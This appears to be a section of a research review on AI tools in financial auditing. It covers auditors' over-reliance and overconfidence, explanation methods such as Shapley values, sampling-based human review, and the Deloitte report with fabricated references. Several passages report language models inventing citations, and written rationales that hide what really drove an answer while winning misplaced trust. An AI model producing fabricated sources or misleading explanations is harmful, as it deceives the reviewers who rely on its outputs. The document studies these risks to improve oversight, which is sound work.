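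Their second experiment is more relevant here. After the loan loss task, which AI does for some of them, auditors would move on to a different client whose estimate contains some problems that are visible on the surface and others that emerge only when the auditor connects several pieces of information. If the theory is right, auditors whose first task was automated should find fewer of the deeper problems, even though AI plays no part in the second task. Half the participants would first rank reasons for finding their work rewarding, to test whether this restores their motivation.

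Holmstrom and Peters planned to recruit about 120 auditors for each experiment. A search for results found only the proposal, so the effect on motivation remains a prediction. The opposite prediction is also reasonable, since auditors who no longer spend days matching invoices may have more energy for difficult questions.

### Overconfidence

Over-reliance and overconfidence are easy to confuse, but either can occur without the other. An auditor short of time may over-rely on a tool by accepting its list despite doubting it. Another may ignore the tool and be far too confident in their own reading of a contract.

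Overconfidence does harm by leading the auditor to do too little work. In the last row of the table, nearly four in ten problems go undetected, but an auditor who still believes the original rates of 80% and 50% thinks the figure is one in ten and sees no need for further procedures.

New auditors may be especially prone to automation bias. *A big 4 firm's use of information technology to control the audit process* (Dowling and Leech, 2014) examined a system that guided auditors through their firm's methodology. Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2018) note that new auditors in this study felt they knew much more with the system than they would have without it, while experienced auditors found it restrictive. Researchers call the new auditors' reaction an "illusion of competence", in which people mistake being able to use the tool for being able to do the audit. However, the study relied on interviews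 and internal documents, which cannot establish whether the new auditors' confidence was justified.

Answering this question would require comparing auditors' confidence with their accuracy while they use an AI tool, and a limited search found no study that did so. In *Male and female auditors' overconfidence*, Hardies, Breesch and Branson (2012) studied auditors who were not using AI. They warned against applying findings about overconfidence in other groups to auditors, but the evidence on AI comes from those other groups.

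Capraro, Marcoccia and Quattrociocchi tested something close to the case of a weak model and a trusting user. They asked people about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and deliberately used a model that was usually wrong about them. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that access to the model's advice lowered accuracy from 27% to 9% and raised confidence from 30% to 76%. The share willing to say "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3%. The effect in an audit could be much smaller, because a drifted audit tool is still right much of the time and an auditor can check the contract.

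People can become overconfident even when AI helps them. Dolan's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (2025) describes research in which AI users scored higher on logical reasoning tests than people working alone but consistently overestimated how well they had done. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports a gain of about 3 points and an overestimate of about 4 in what is probably the same study, by Fernandes and colleagues.

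But this does not always happen. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) found in one study that confidence tracked accuracy less well among people who had asked for AI advice, but found no such effect in a second study.

The confidence the tool states may matter too. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), people's confidence in themselves moved toward the confidence the AI displayed. This brought some people's confidence closer to their accuracy, but moved it further away for those who were already overconfident but less sure than the AI. A drifted tool could worsen auditors' overconfidence in this way if it still labeled its answers "95% confident" after its accuracy had fallen.

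### Do firms that invest in AI do better audits?

In the best-known study, audit firms that invested heavily in AI had better results, the opposite of what we would expect if weakening tools and trusting auditors were ruining audits. Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues (2022), in *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?*, used the CVs of more than 310,000 employees of the 36 largest US audit firms to calculate how much each firm's share of AI workers had grown over three years. They counted a person as an AI worker if the job record mentioned skills such as machine learning. They then tested whether clients of firms whose share had grown more were less likely to restate their accounts, after adjusting for the client's size, finances and industry and for the year.

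One standard deviation more growth in an audit firm's AI workers was associated with a 5-percentage-point lower chance of a restatement, compared with an average of about 14%. The article calls this a 5.0% reduction, but the estimate is in percentage points. For material restatements, the drop was 1.4 points from an average of about 3%. The clients' own AI hiring and the audit firm's hiring of general data analysts made almost no difference, so the result is less likely to reflect only a general preference for technology.

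The size of the effect is a reason for some caution. An increase of one standard deviation, or seven more AI workers per 10,000 employees, went with more than a third fewer restatements. A small central team could have this effect by building tools that everyone uses, but firms that hired such teams may also have improved in other ways. The result is also probably less precise than it looks. The data cover 20,010 yearly accounts but only 36 firms, and all of a firm's clients share the same AI figure in a given year. The researchers allowed for similarities between one client's accounts in different years, but not between clients of the same firm.

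Law and Shen (2024), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?*, compared clients of 648 US audit offices before and after each office hired its first AI employee, using offices without one as a control group. The chance of a serious "Big R" restatement fell by 1.2 percentage points, about 35% of its average, but this was significant only at the 10% level. Restatements as a whole did not fall. The estimated drop in restatements involving the SEC was 125% of their average rate, which is impossible because a rate cannot fall below zero. Estimates of rare events can be this rough.

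They also studied the warnings auditors must give readers when they doubt that a company can stay in business for the next year. At offices that hired AI staff, auditors gave this warning to fewer companies that went on to survive, but just as many companies went bankrupt without one. AI seems to have reduced false alarms but not missed bankruptcies, though these are rare enough that the study could have missed a small improvement. Fedyk and colleagues found no link between AI and either kind of error.

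The two studies also have conflicting findings on staffing, which affects how many people will learn the work. Fedyk and colleagues linked AI investment to 11.8% fewer junior accounting staff after four years. Law and Shen found 4.3% more auditors at offices with AI staff, with the increase mainly at junior and middle levels.

#### Fewer restatements can mean fewer discoveries

Restatements are an awkward measure here because a company can correct an error only after someone finds it. *Client AI Adoption and Auditing*, a working paper on AI use by audited companies, links some kinds of AI to more restatements but not to more material misstatements, and interprets this as better detection. Conversely, if a tool misses an error this year and next year's auditor trusts the same tool, the error may never surface, and the firm's restatement record will look better than it should.

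The PCAOB found significant deficiencies in 5% of the EY audits it inspected in 2025, down from 28% in 2024. CFO Dive reports that EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and talent. But EY also removed unnecessary audit steps and spent more on training and pay. It introduced generative and agentic AI only in 2026, too late to affect the 2025 result.

The standard of inspection may also have changed. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) reports that the Big Four's combined rate fell from 20% to 8% in one year, more than the earlier trend would suggest. It argues that a laxer regulator is a more plausible cause than sudden improvement at all four firms, but admits that this is speculation. Inspected audits also rarely lead to restatements. According to the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, only one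 of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 did.

#### How an average gain can hide a failing tool

Even if AI has made audits better on average, one tool may be failing badly. Partners told Fedyk and colleagues that firms had up to 30 or 40 AI-based tools. Suppose a firm has 40 tools, each used for a different task, and each task involves 100 problems a year. When auditors did everything by hand, they missed 30 problems per task, or 1,200 in total. With the tools they miss 10 per task, or 400.

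One tool then drifts, and because the auditors who use it have lost the habit of checking for themselves, they miss about 38 problems on that task. The firm's total rises from 400 to 428. This is still 64% below the old total, so a study of the whole firm would correctly show a large improvement. On that task, however, the audits are worse than they were before the firm had any tool.

A study like Fedyk's would also reveal the decline late. The researchers ended their main analysis with accounts for 2017 to allow up to three years for errors to come to light. With the same allowance, if a tool weakened during audits of 2026 accounts, the effects might not be fully visible until 2029.

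## Do explanations help auditors notice a wrong output?

Auditors would detect a failing tool sooner if they noticed individual wrong outputs. An explanation might help them do this. For example, beside a score of 0.91, the tool might show that the entry scored high mainly because someone posted it on a Sunday. But an explanation might also make a wrong output more convincing.

The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) of how firms certify their tools defines interpretability as the ability to understand how a tool reached an output, and explainability as the ability to understand and explain why. For a scoring model, the "how" is the calculation that turns an entry into a score, and the "why" might be the two or three features that most affected the score. The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025), guidance published the same day, lets the level of explainability vary with the tool's use and accepts approximate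 explanations that a firm adds to a finished model.

Auditors need a reason as well as a score because the reason affects what they do next. If an entry scored high because of its timing, the auditor might ask who had access to the system that day, but if the amount was unusual, they would check the invoice. The audit file needs reasons too. According to *12 Building blocks for controlled use of auditing tools* (2025), from the Dutch financial markets regulator (AFM), the file must let an experienced auditor understand the work, its results and its conclusions. A file that records only "score 0.91, no issue found" would not meet this requirement. *Impact of AI on Auditors* (2025), from Australia's auditing standards board (AUASB), adds that auditors may be unable to challenge a company's judgements if nobody can explain the data and logic their own tool used.

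### How feature attribution works

A feature attribution divides a model's score among the features of the entry. Suppose the average entry scores 0.20 and one entry scores 0.91:

0.20 (baseline) + 0.40 (weekend posting) + 0.25 (rare pair of accounts) + 0.06 (amount) = 0.91

One way to calculate these contributions is with Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a game among its players. Here the features are the players and the score is the outcome. The method reveals the features to the model one at a time and notes how much each one changes the score. Because the change can depend on what the model already knows, the method averages it over every possible order. In this example, the model might give these scores:

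| What the model knows about the entry | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 |
| Weekend posting only | 0.50 |
| Rare pair of accounts only | 0.35 |
| Weekend posting and rare pair | 0.85 |
| Weekend posting, rare pair and amount | 0.91 |

Weekend posting adds 0.30 if it comes before the pair of accounts and 0.50 if it comes after, so its Shapley value is 0.40. The pair adds 0.15 or 0.35, an average of 0.25. The amount is assumed to add 0.06 in any order. For a model with n features, the value of feature i is:

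φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

S stands for each possible set of the other features, |S| for the number of features in it, and v(S) for the score when the model is given only those features. The first bracket is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

The number of sets doubles with every feature. The journal entries studied in *XAI in the Audit Domain* (Gnoss, Schultz and Tropmann-Frick, 2022) had 25 attributes each, which gives more than 33 million sets. Software such as SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) therefore estimates the values from a sample, filling in the "unknown" features with values drawn at random.

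LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many altered copies of the entry, records how the model scores each one, and fits a linear model (a simple weighted sum) to the copies most like the original. The weights serve as the explanation. *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (2019) describes a version of SHAP that uses LIME's linear model to estimate Shapley values.

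Autoencoders are harder to explain because they produce a rebuilt entry instead of a single score. Gnoss and his co-authors worked around this by having an autoencoder label 6,643 revenue entries from a food company as regular or suspicious, then training three other models to reproduce the labels. In the logistic regression, the amount had the strongest effect. In the decision tree, the amount ranked fifth, and whether the entry was a debit ranked first. The two rankings measure importance differently, so they need not agree, but an auditor who saw only one might take it for the only possible explanation. Both rankings also describe the models trained on the labels, and the researchers had to assume that the autoencoder relied on the same features.

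Explanations are also hard to read when the data has too many columns. The 11 fields of the Philadelphia payments became 5,588 columns, so *RESHAPE* (Müller, Schreyer and colleagues, 2022) combines the columns' contributions by field.

### What an attribution shows about errors and drift

An attribution shows what affected the score, not whether the entry is wrong. An emergency repair that the company paid for on a Sunday could have the same attribution as a fake invoice.

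An attribution also doesn't show whether the model has drifted. Suppose the client starts running its billing every weekend. Weekend posting is now ordinary, but the model still adds 0.40 for it, and the explanation correctly shows +0.40 even though the model is out of date. An auditor who knows about the new billing run could still notice from the explanation that the reason no longer makes sense, which the score alone would not have revealed.

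The FRC gives a fictional example in which a tool's reasons for flagging some journal entries lead auditors to others it missed. The tool flags entries at a retailer because their amounts are unusual for their description and time of posting. The auditors find that the amounts are correct, so they suspect the other entries with that description, which the tool had not flagged. They discover that those entries have the wrong description, although the transactions are genuine. This is a rare case of an explanation helping with an error of omission. It depends on auditors asking why a false alarm occurred instead of dismissing it, which the fictional firm's methodology requires.

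Attributions may also help the central team that monitors the tool, if it tracks them over time. Suppose the average flagged entry breaks down as follows:

| Average contribution | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Weekend posting | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Rare pair of accounts | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Amount | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average score | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A team that monitored only the average score would see no change, even though the tool now flags entries mainly for their timing instead of their accounts. The population stability index would probably also show the increase in weekend entries, but it would rise just as much for a change in a feature that the model barely uses. Attributions give more weight to changes that affect the scores.

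The team has to keep the same comparison group from year to year. Many of this year's entries were posted at weekends, so if the team recalculated the baseline from them, weekend posting would look less unusual and its contribution would shrink. Even with a fixed baseline, attributions cannot reveal pure concept drift, and neither can the population stability index. A limited search found no study that tested this kind of monitoring on an audit tool.

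### When do explanations reduce over-reliance?

Early experiments outside auditing were discouraging. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues studied tasks that people and the AI did about equally well, so accepting every answer was not the best strategy. People performed no better when they saw explanations than when they saw only the AI's answer. The explanations seemed to make people more likely to accept the answer whether it was right or wrong.

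Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed a reason. They argued that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right, so an explanation should reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking easier. In one of the earlier tasks, people answered questions about a written passage, and the AI's explanation saved them little work because it took about as much effort to read as the passage.

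The researchers tested this idea with 731 people who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation. In harder mazes, people who saw an explanation accepted fewer wrong answers than those who saw only the AI's prediction. The benefit was larger when the explanation was easier to follow. Over-reliance also fell when people earned more for a correct answer.

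A maze is an unusually favourable case for explanations, because anyone can follow a suggested route and see whether it reaches the exit. A feature attribution makes the reason for an output easy to check, but not the output itself. An auditor can confirm in seconds that someone posted an entry on a Sunday, but must still find the invoice to learn whether the entry is right.

Later results mostly fit this distinction. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) reports that heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the AI, helped experts with real job tasks. An expert can look at the highlighted spot and judge it directly. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) studied explanations that are much harder to check. In the study, 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations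 without AI, with unexplained AI recommendations, or with recommendations and a written rationale. Both groups with AI did better than the group without it. The rationales made people follow the recommendations more often, but their decisions were no better than with unexplained advice. Nobody can quickly verify a rationale for why a new idea will fail, so the evaluators may have judged it by how coherent it was.

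People may also choose not to read an explanation. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers with access to an AI's predictions of default. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought the predictions but avoided explanations that could reveal that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers. In a second experiment, they undervalued explanations even when reading them would have made their decisions more accurate. Auditors have different incentives, but an auditor who is over budget also has a reason not to open an explanation that might create more work.

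### Experiments with auditors

*Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) reports the most relevant experiment with auditors. In it, 98 audit managers, with an average of seven years' experience, assessed the amount that a fictional insurer had set aside for claims. The audit firm's evidence suggested that this amount was $28 million too low, mainly because the insurer forecast less driving than the firm did. Some managers read that the evidence came from a human specialist, and others that it came from an AI system. Some received a report that only briefly outlined the method, while others received one that also had a section on the factors behind the driving forecast.

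The corrections that managers proposed, and their share of the full $28 million, were:

| | Human specialist | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Brief explanation | $19.2 million (69%) | $12.8 million (46%) |
| Fuller explanation | $15.7 million (56%) | $16.7 million (60%) |

Managers gave the AI system's evidence significantly less weight than the specialist's when the explanation was brief (p = 0.02, one-tailed), but the gap disappeared when the explanation was fuller. It is less clear that the fuller explanation increased reliance on the AI system, because the rise from $12.8 million to $16.7 million could easily be chance (p = 0.10, one-tailed, or about 0.20 two-tailed). The study's main statistical test was significant, but it compared only the two groups with brief explanations, so it does not show whether the fuller explanation increased reliance.

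A fuller explanation may therefore reduce algorithm aversion, but the experiment did not test whether it helps auditors spot a mistake. The firm's evidence pointed to the same $28 million shortfall in every version, and the researchers measured only how much of the correction the managers accepted. One hint that fuller explanations might help is that managers who read the human specialist's fuller report accepted less of the correction, perhaps because the details gave them something to criticise, though that difference was not significant either (p = 0.13, one-tailed).

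*Through the Looking Glass* (Watson, 2024), a dissertation on reliance on AI in accounting, tested two ways to reduce aversion to AI. Participants relied on the tool more when they were told about its past reliability. Explaining its process had no significant effect, although the experiment may have been too small to detect one. The first result is a concern if a tool has drifted, because a good record from two years ago could lead auditors to rely on the tool more when they should be more careful.

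A limited search found no experiment that compared how many wrong outputs auditors noticed with and without explanations. Such an experiment would also need to include correct outputs, because an explanation that made auditors reject more outputs, whether right or wrong, would help them catch more errors without improving their judgement.

### Source citations and stated reasoning

A tool built on a language model can cite the passages that support its answer or write out the reasoning behind it. Unlike written reasoning, a citation gives the auditor something outside the tool to check, though both look like explanations.

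As an example of good practice, the AFM describes a tool that shows "snips" of the source document beside the information the auditor was looking for. It considers a tool that gives answers with no visible reference to a source bad practice. The FRC describes how a firm might build citations into a tool that summarises board minutes. The tool first divides the minutes into segments with fixed identifiers, then prompts the model to cite a segment for every part of the summary. The FRC expects this to reduce hallucinations as well as help the reviewer, because a model is less likely to fabricate a statement if it must give a source.

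Citations can make checking faster. In the earlier example, an auditor had to check 200 contracts, on average, to find one error, which took about 33 hours. If the tool displays the relevant clause beside its summary and each check takes 30 seconds, the same work takes 100 minutes. This helps only if the auditor reads the clause. A model can cite a passage that doesn't support its statement, and an auditor who sees a citation may assume that it does.

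Citations are much less useful for catching omissions. If the tool misses the lease in a logistics contract, it makes no statement about the lease, so the auditor has no citation to check. Having the tool report on every contract, including those where it found nothing, partly addresses this. In another FRC example, a tool records whether certain signs of risk, such as a refund clause, are present or absent in each contract. An auditor could read some of the contracts with "absent" results in full, though this would take far longer than checking a quoted clause.

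The FRC also suggests using the model's "chain of thought", the steps it writes on the way to an answer, as a form of explanation. Its aim is to stop auditors from misinterpreting a sound output, which is narrower than helping them catch a wrong one. Stated reasoning can leave out what actually drove the answer, and a coherent account may inspire more trust than it deserves. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) examined an AI agent that could depart from a fraud model's classification and justify doing so in writing. The agent's coherent rationales created misplaced confidence and were not evidence of better judgement. The study recommends measuring people's reliance on an output separately from their reliance on its explanation.

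Stated reasoning can still be useful as an argument to check. If the tool writes that a contract contains a lease because clause 4 gives the company sole use of a warehouse, the auditor can read clause 4 and apply IFRS 16, whether or not that clause actually led the model to its answer. An explanation such as "the terms are consistent with a lease" gives the auditor nothing to check. *Skeptical Chatbot* (De Silva, Halloluwa and colleagues, 2026) proposes a chatbot for auditors that would combine chain-of-thought prompting with SHAP and LIME to make AI reasoning transparent. To help auditors catch errors, its explanations would need to be as specific as the one about clause 4.

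### Verifiable outputs or simpler models?

The AFM asks that an AI tool's outputs be verifiable or replicable, which is different from asking for an explanation of the model. It prefers verification, for example against source documents. Where exact verification isn't feasible, as when a model estimates a figure in the accounts, the firm may show that a well-tested version reproduces the result within an acceptable margin. The AFM still wants auditors to see the relevant choices the tool made. It compares this to reviewing a colleague's work, where the reviewer cannot see into the colleague's mind but can follow documented steps.

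Verifiability is the better requirement for catching wrong outputs because it directs the auditor to the contract or invoice instead of the model. It also meets the condition Vasconcelos and colleagues identified, as long as the tool makes the source easy to find. But it works only for outputs that have a source, such as a quoted lease term. Nothing in the client's records corresponds to a score of 0.91, though an attribution for the score at least suggests where to look.

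Replicability is much weaker protection, because a model that has drifted can reproduce the same poor result every time. Replication shows that the file describes the procedure correctly and that nobody has altered the result. It supports the accuracy of the result only if the firm's tests of the model are still valid, and drift makes those tests out of date.

A firm can also use a model that people can read without a separate explanation. In a small decision tree, an auditor can follow an entry from one split to the next. In a logistic regression, each feature multiplies the odds that an entry is suspicious by a fixed amount. If weekend posting doubles the odds, an entry with odds of 1 to 4 (a probability of 20%) moves to 2 to 4 (33%). In both cases, the auditor sees the model's actual calculation rather than an approximation. Someone who knows that the client has started weekend billing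 could spot that the weight on weekend posting is outdated before the tool scores any entries.

Readable models drift too, and they may miss patterns that a more complex model would find. The FRC's fictional firm therefore runs fixed rules alongside its AI model. The rules catch entries that someone regularly posts to unusual accounts, which the model may miss. The firm can plant errors to measure how much more the complex model finds, and so decide whether it is worth having. If a readable model catches 24 of 30 planted errors and a neural network catches 25, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the firm has little reason to choose the neural network, which it cannot read.

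## Does human review catch what the tool gets wrong?

Displaying a source document beside a tool's output helps only if somebody compares the two. Audit firms count on human review for this, meaning that a person checks the output before the auditors rely on it. That review can range from glancing at a summary to redoing the whole task, and which errors the reviewer can catch depends on how thorough it is.

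### Checking, approving and redoing

Suppose a tool reads 300 contracts and summarizes the 40 it identifies as containing a lease. A reviewer who compares each summary with its contract can catch fabricated clauses, distorted terms and contracts that contain no lease. The reviewer will miss any lease in the other 260 contracts because they never open them.

When an agent does the work, a person may approve its steps along the way. The FRC calls this oversight and uses "review" for checks of final outputs. For example, before the agent reads any contracts, an approver could reject a plan to search only documents with "lease" in the title. If nobody catches such an error early, it can grow in later steps and force the team to repeat the whole job. But an agent can also carry out a sensible plan badly, and the approver sees only the points at which the designers chose to require a decision.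 In some systems the model refers decisions to a person when its confidence is low, but this doesn't catch the mistakes it makes with high confidence.

To redo the task, an auditor reads all 300 contracts without the tool's list and then compares the results. This is the best way to find omissions, but it takes as long as working without the tool. It can still fail if the tool and the auditor both miss a lease hidden in a logistics contract.

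A firm can combine these forms. The FRC says a review may involve forming an independent view of some or all of the output. For example, an auditor might list the risks of material misstatement at a client and compare the list with the tool's.

Reviewers may not do the review their firm has in mind. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which participants were asked to oversee an AI system that graded students' tests. Most initially set out to grade every test themselves and compare the marks. Others wanted to look at extreme cases, such as full marks or zero, or at students whom the AI had narrowly failed. Some favoured tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. An audit team told only to "review the output" could likewise do far more work than the firm intended, or choose the contracts that are quickest to read.

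### The board-minutes example

Auditors read a company's board minutes to learn about its business and spot risks. In one of the FRC's fictional examples, a firm uses a language model to summarise the minutes. The model summarises each meeting, looks for themes across the year, and then combines the two. Its instructions are to include any matter whose relevance is unclear.

The auditor must still read the minutes to confirm that the summary is complete and accurate. Passages need a closer look when the part of the summary based on them affects the risk assessment or conflicts with what the auditor already knew about the company. The firm also suggests giving the review to someone who understands the company, since someone unfamiliar with it might not notice if the summary left out a dispute with its largest customer.

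Reading the full minutes to check a summary mostly repeats the task, so the summary saves less time than it might seem to. Suppose the minutes run to 240 pages and take eight hours to read. Without the tool, the auditor then spends four hours rereading important passages and writing notes. If the summary halves those four hours, the job takes ten hours instead of twelve. Checking only the passages the summary cites might take three hours in all, but the auditor would probably not notice anything the summary left out.

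These hours are invented, and the FRC's example gives no estimate of the saving. Much of the benefit may be in quality, because the model might link remarks from meetings in March and October whose connection a tired reader would miss.

The example leaves open whether the auditor should read the minutes before or after the summary. The firm wants the summary to focus the auditor's reading, which implies that the auditor reads it first. But an auditor who knows what the tool flagged as important may skim the rest of the minutes, where anything the tool missed would be.

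### When would lighter review be enough?

The fictional firm considered building a more complex system whose summaries might be good enough for the auditor to skip the minutes. It rejected the idea because it doubted current models could reach that quality consistently, and because having the auditor read the minutes was a more efficient way to gain confidence in the result. The firm would also have had to accept fewer errors when certifying such a system.

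The FRC does accept lighter review in another example, where a tool scores a company's contracts for the risk that the company has recorded revenue wrongly. The auditor tests the contracts that score above a threshold. The auditor also considers whether the selection fits what they know about the company and watches for signs of trouble during testing, but nobody checks each score.

Lighter review is easier to justify here because the tool is used only to select contracts, and the auditor still tests each one selected. If a harmless contract scores too high, testing it wastes time but misleads no one. The greater concern is that a risky contract may score too low and go unexamined.

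The example depends on test results being a good guide to the tool's accuracy in use, which is true only until the tool drifts. A firm that has stopped checking contracts individually therefore needs to keep measuring the tool's accuracy.

Heavier review may also be needed when auditors write their own prompts, because the firm's central tests are then a less reliable guide to the answers they will get. The guidance also says that reviewers may be unable to find some errors reliably, and that this is a reason to control more tightly when and how auditors use the tool.

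### How many outputs must a reviewer check?

Firms may ask reviewers to check a sample of outputs instead of all of them. If 5% of outputs are wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen outputs are all correct is 0.95ⁿ. This first falls below 5% at n = 59, so a reviewer must check 59 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

Meeting an error is not the same as recognising it. If e is the share of outputs that are wrong and s is the share of errors the reviewer recognises, the number needed is:

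n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − e × s)

With e at 5% and s at 50%, the reviewer needs 119 outputs. The numbers rise quickly when errors are rarer or harder to see:

| Outputs that are wrong | Reviewer recognises every error | Reviewer recognises half | Reviewer recognises one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 598 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 1,197 | 5,990 |

A firm that assumes its reviewers catch every error will therefore be too confident. If one output in twenty is wrong and reviewers recognise only half the errors, there is a 22% chance that they will check 59 outputs and report no errors.

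The calculation assumes that the sample is random and that all errors are equally easy to recognise. But a reviewer may spot every wrong date and never notice a missing obligation. Checking more outputs will not then reveal the missing obligations.

Finding an error also does little to fix the outputs that nobody checked. Suppose a tool produces 1,000 summaries, 50 of them wrong. A reviewer who checks 119 and recognises half the errors in them will find about three, leaving about 47. The sample is meant to show whether the team can rely on the other summaries, so correcting those three is not enough.

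### What experiments with reviewers found

Experiments with auditors have mostly tested whether they accept good evidence from a tool. Two studies from 2026 gave reviewers incorrect outputs, but neither involved auditors.

#### Teachers correcting a wrong grade

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, report an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with five answers, already marked correct or incorrect, and a proposed score of 5 out of 10. The score was always wrong. In the "harsh" version, four answers were correct and the student deserved 8, while in the "lenient" version only one was correct and the student deserved 2. Half the teachers read that the score came from a colleague, and half that it came from an AI system. They then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from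 the deserved one:

| Average distance from the deserved grade | Score from a colleague | Score from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh score (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Lenient score (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

The study's main result is that the distance was 22% larger when a harsh score came from AI. This is a difference of 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50) in a regression that adjusts for the teachers' characteristics. The raw averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. For lenient scores, the label made no significant difference, but the interval runs from −0.63 to 0.41, so the experiment does not rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh scores.

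The label may matter less than how poorly the teachers corrected the score in every condition. A teacher who accepted the 5 would be off by three points. The averages in the table are 46% to 64% of that error, even though anyone could find the deserved grade by counting the correct answers. Some teachers may have had good reasons to weight the five answers unequally, so not all of the remaining gap is a failure of review. Still, review left much of an obvious error uncorrected, whether it came from a person or a machine.

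It is unclear why a harsh score from AI was harder to overturn. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence, but teachers rated the AI grader's ability below the human grader's in both versions. They gave these ratings after grading, so they may partly have been justifying decisions they had already made.

For an auditor, a harsh score is like a false alarm, and a lenient score is like a clean result for an entry that is wrong. The second error is more dangerous in an audit, and the AI label had no clear effect with lenient scores. Unlike the teachers, auditors may also accept a clean result to avoid extra work or conflict with the client. In *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, Dolan (2026) reports that Megalokonomou cautioned against generalising directly to other professions.

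#### Do warnings help?

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested whether a warning makes people better at rejecting wrong advice. Their participants, who were not medical experts, classified images of fictitious tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI system recommended an answer for each of 60 samples and was wrong on 10, all of the same kind, much as a drifted tool might keep missing one kind of entry.

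In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong. In the second and third, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, the warning said only that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The third also had a group that worked without AI. The table shows how often participants misclassified the samples on which the AI was wrong:

| | Warned | Not warned | Worked without AI |
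|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 13% | 29% | – |
| Second experiment | 17% | about 30% | – |
| Third experiment | 32% | 35% | 4% |

The warnings seemed to help in the first two experiments, although in the first the difference was significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted task. Wording may matter too. Another group in the first experiment read the same information phrased as 80% of the recommendations being correct. They misclassified 20% of these samples, a rate not significantly different from that of either of the other groups.

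In the third experiment, the warning from the second experiment had almost no effect while the AI was giving advice. Even after a warning, participants with AI help made about eight times as many errors on these samples as unassisted participants, who did the task almost perfectly.

More than 80% of the participants who had the AI's help said they had noticed errors, and on average they estimated that about 20% of its recommendations were wrong, close to the true 17%. Knowing roughly how often the tool was wrong was evidently not enough for them to recognize which recommendations were wrong.

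The researchers then switched the AI off and had everyone continue alone. On the same kind of sample, people who had used the AI with a warning now made errors 15% of the time, those who had used it without a warning 24%, and those who had never used it 6%. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning protected people from adopting the AI's mistake, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the unassisted one. However, the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the evidence for protection is weaker than this conclusion suggests.

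Auditors may do better than these participants because they have professional training and other people review their files. But the evidence needed to reject the AI's advice was on the same screen, whereas an auditor may have to find and read a 90-page contract.

#### Professionals err in both directions

Experts can also defer to bad advice. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 flight simulation in which an automated checklist gave pilots the wrong engine to shut down during a fire. Three quarters of the pilots using it shut that engine down despite contrary cockpit readings, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist.

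But Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that seeing the predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent, although the two overlapped. An auditor could make the same mistake by reading a contract, seeing that the tool agrees, and counting the agreement as a second piece of evidence when both relied on the same misleading clause.

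### A report with false references

A limited search found no audit inspection finding or disciplinary case in which over-reliance on an AI tool was the deciding issue. The best-documented failure at a Big Four firm occurred in consulting work. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the rules and IT system the department uses to enforce welfare recipients' obligations. The contract called this an "independent assurance review", but it was not an audit of financial statements, and the standards for such audits did not apply.

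The department published the 237-page report in July 2025. The report cited research papers that do not exist and included a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment, according to Fortune (2025). Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed these false references and alerted the media. Deloitte later refunded more than A$97,000 of a contract worth about A$440,000, CFO Dive reported.

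A letter from Deloitte, released in the Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/084* (2025), explains that the errors arose when the team used generative AI at the end of the project to shorten an existing summary of a court case and to "complete and format citations". A language model asked to complete a citation may supply a plausible title or page number, which adds content as well as changing the format. A team might well give both tasks only a light review because they look clerical.

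Everyone on the team had received training that stressed checking outputs against sources. The letter says people reviewed the output and corrected some of the errors but not all. Six weeks later, in an apology to the department, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The two letters don't make clear whether reviewers checked the references and missed the false ones, or never properly checked them.

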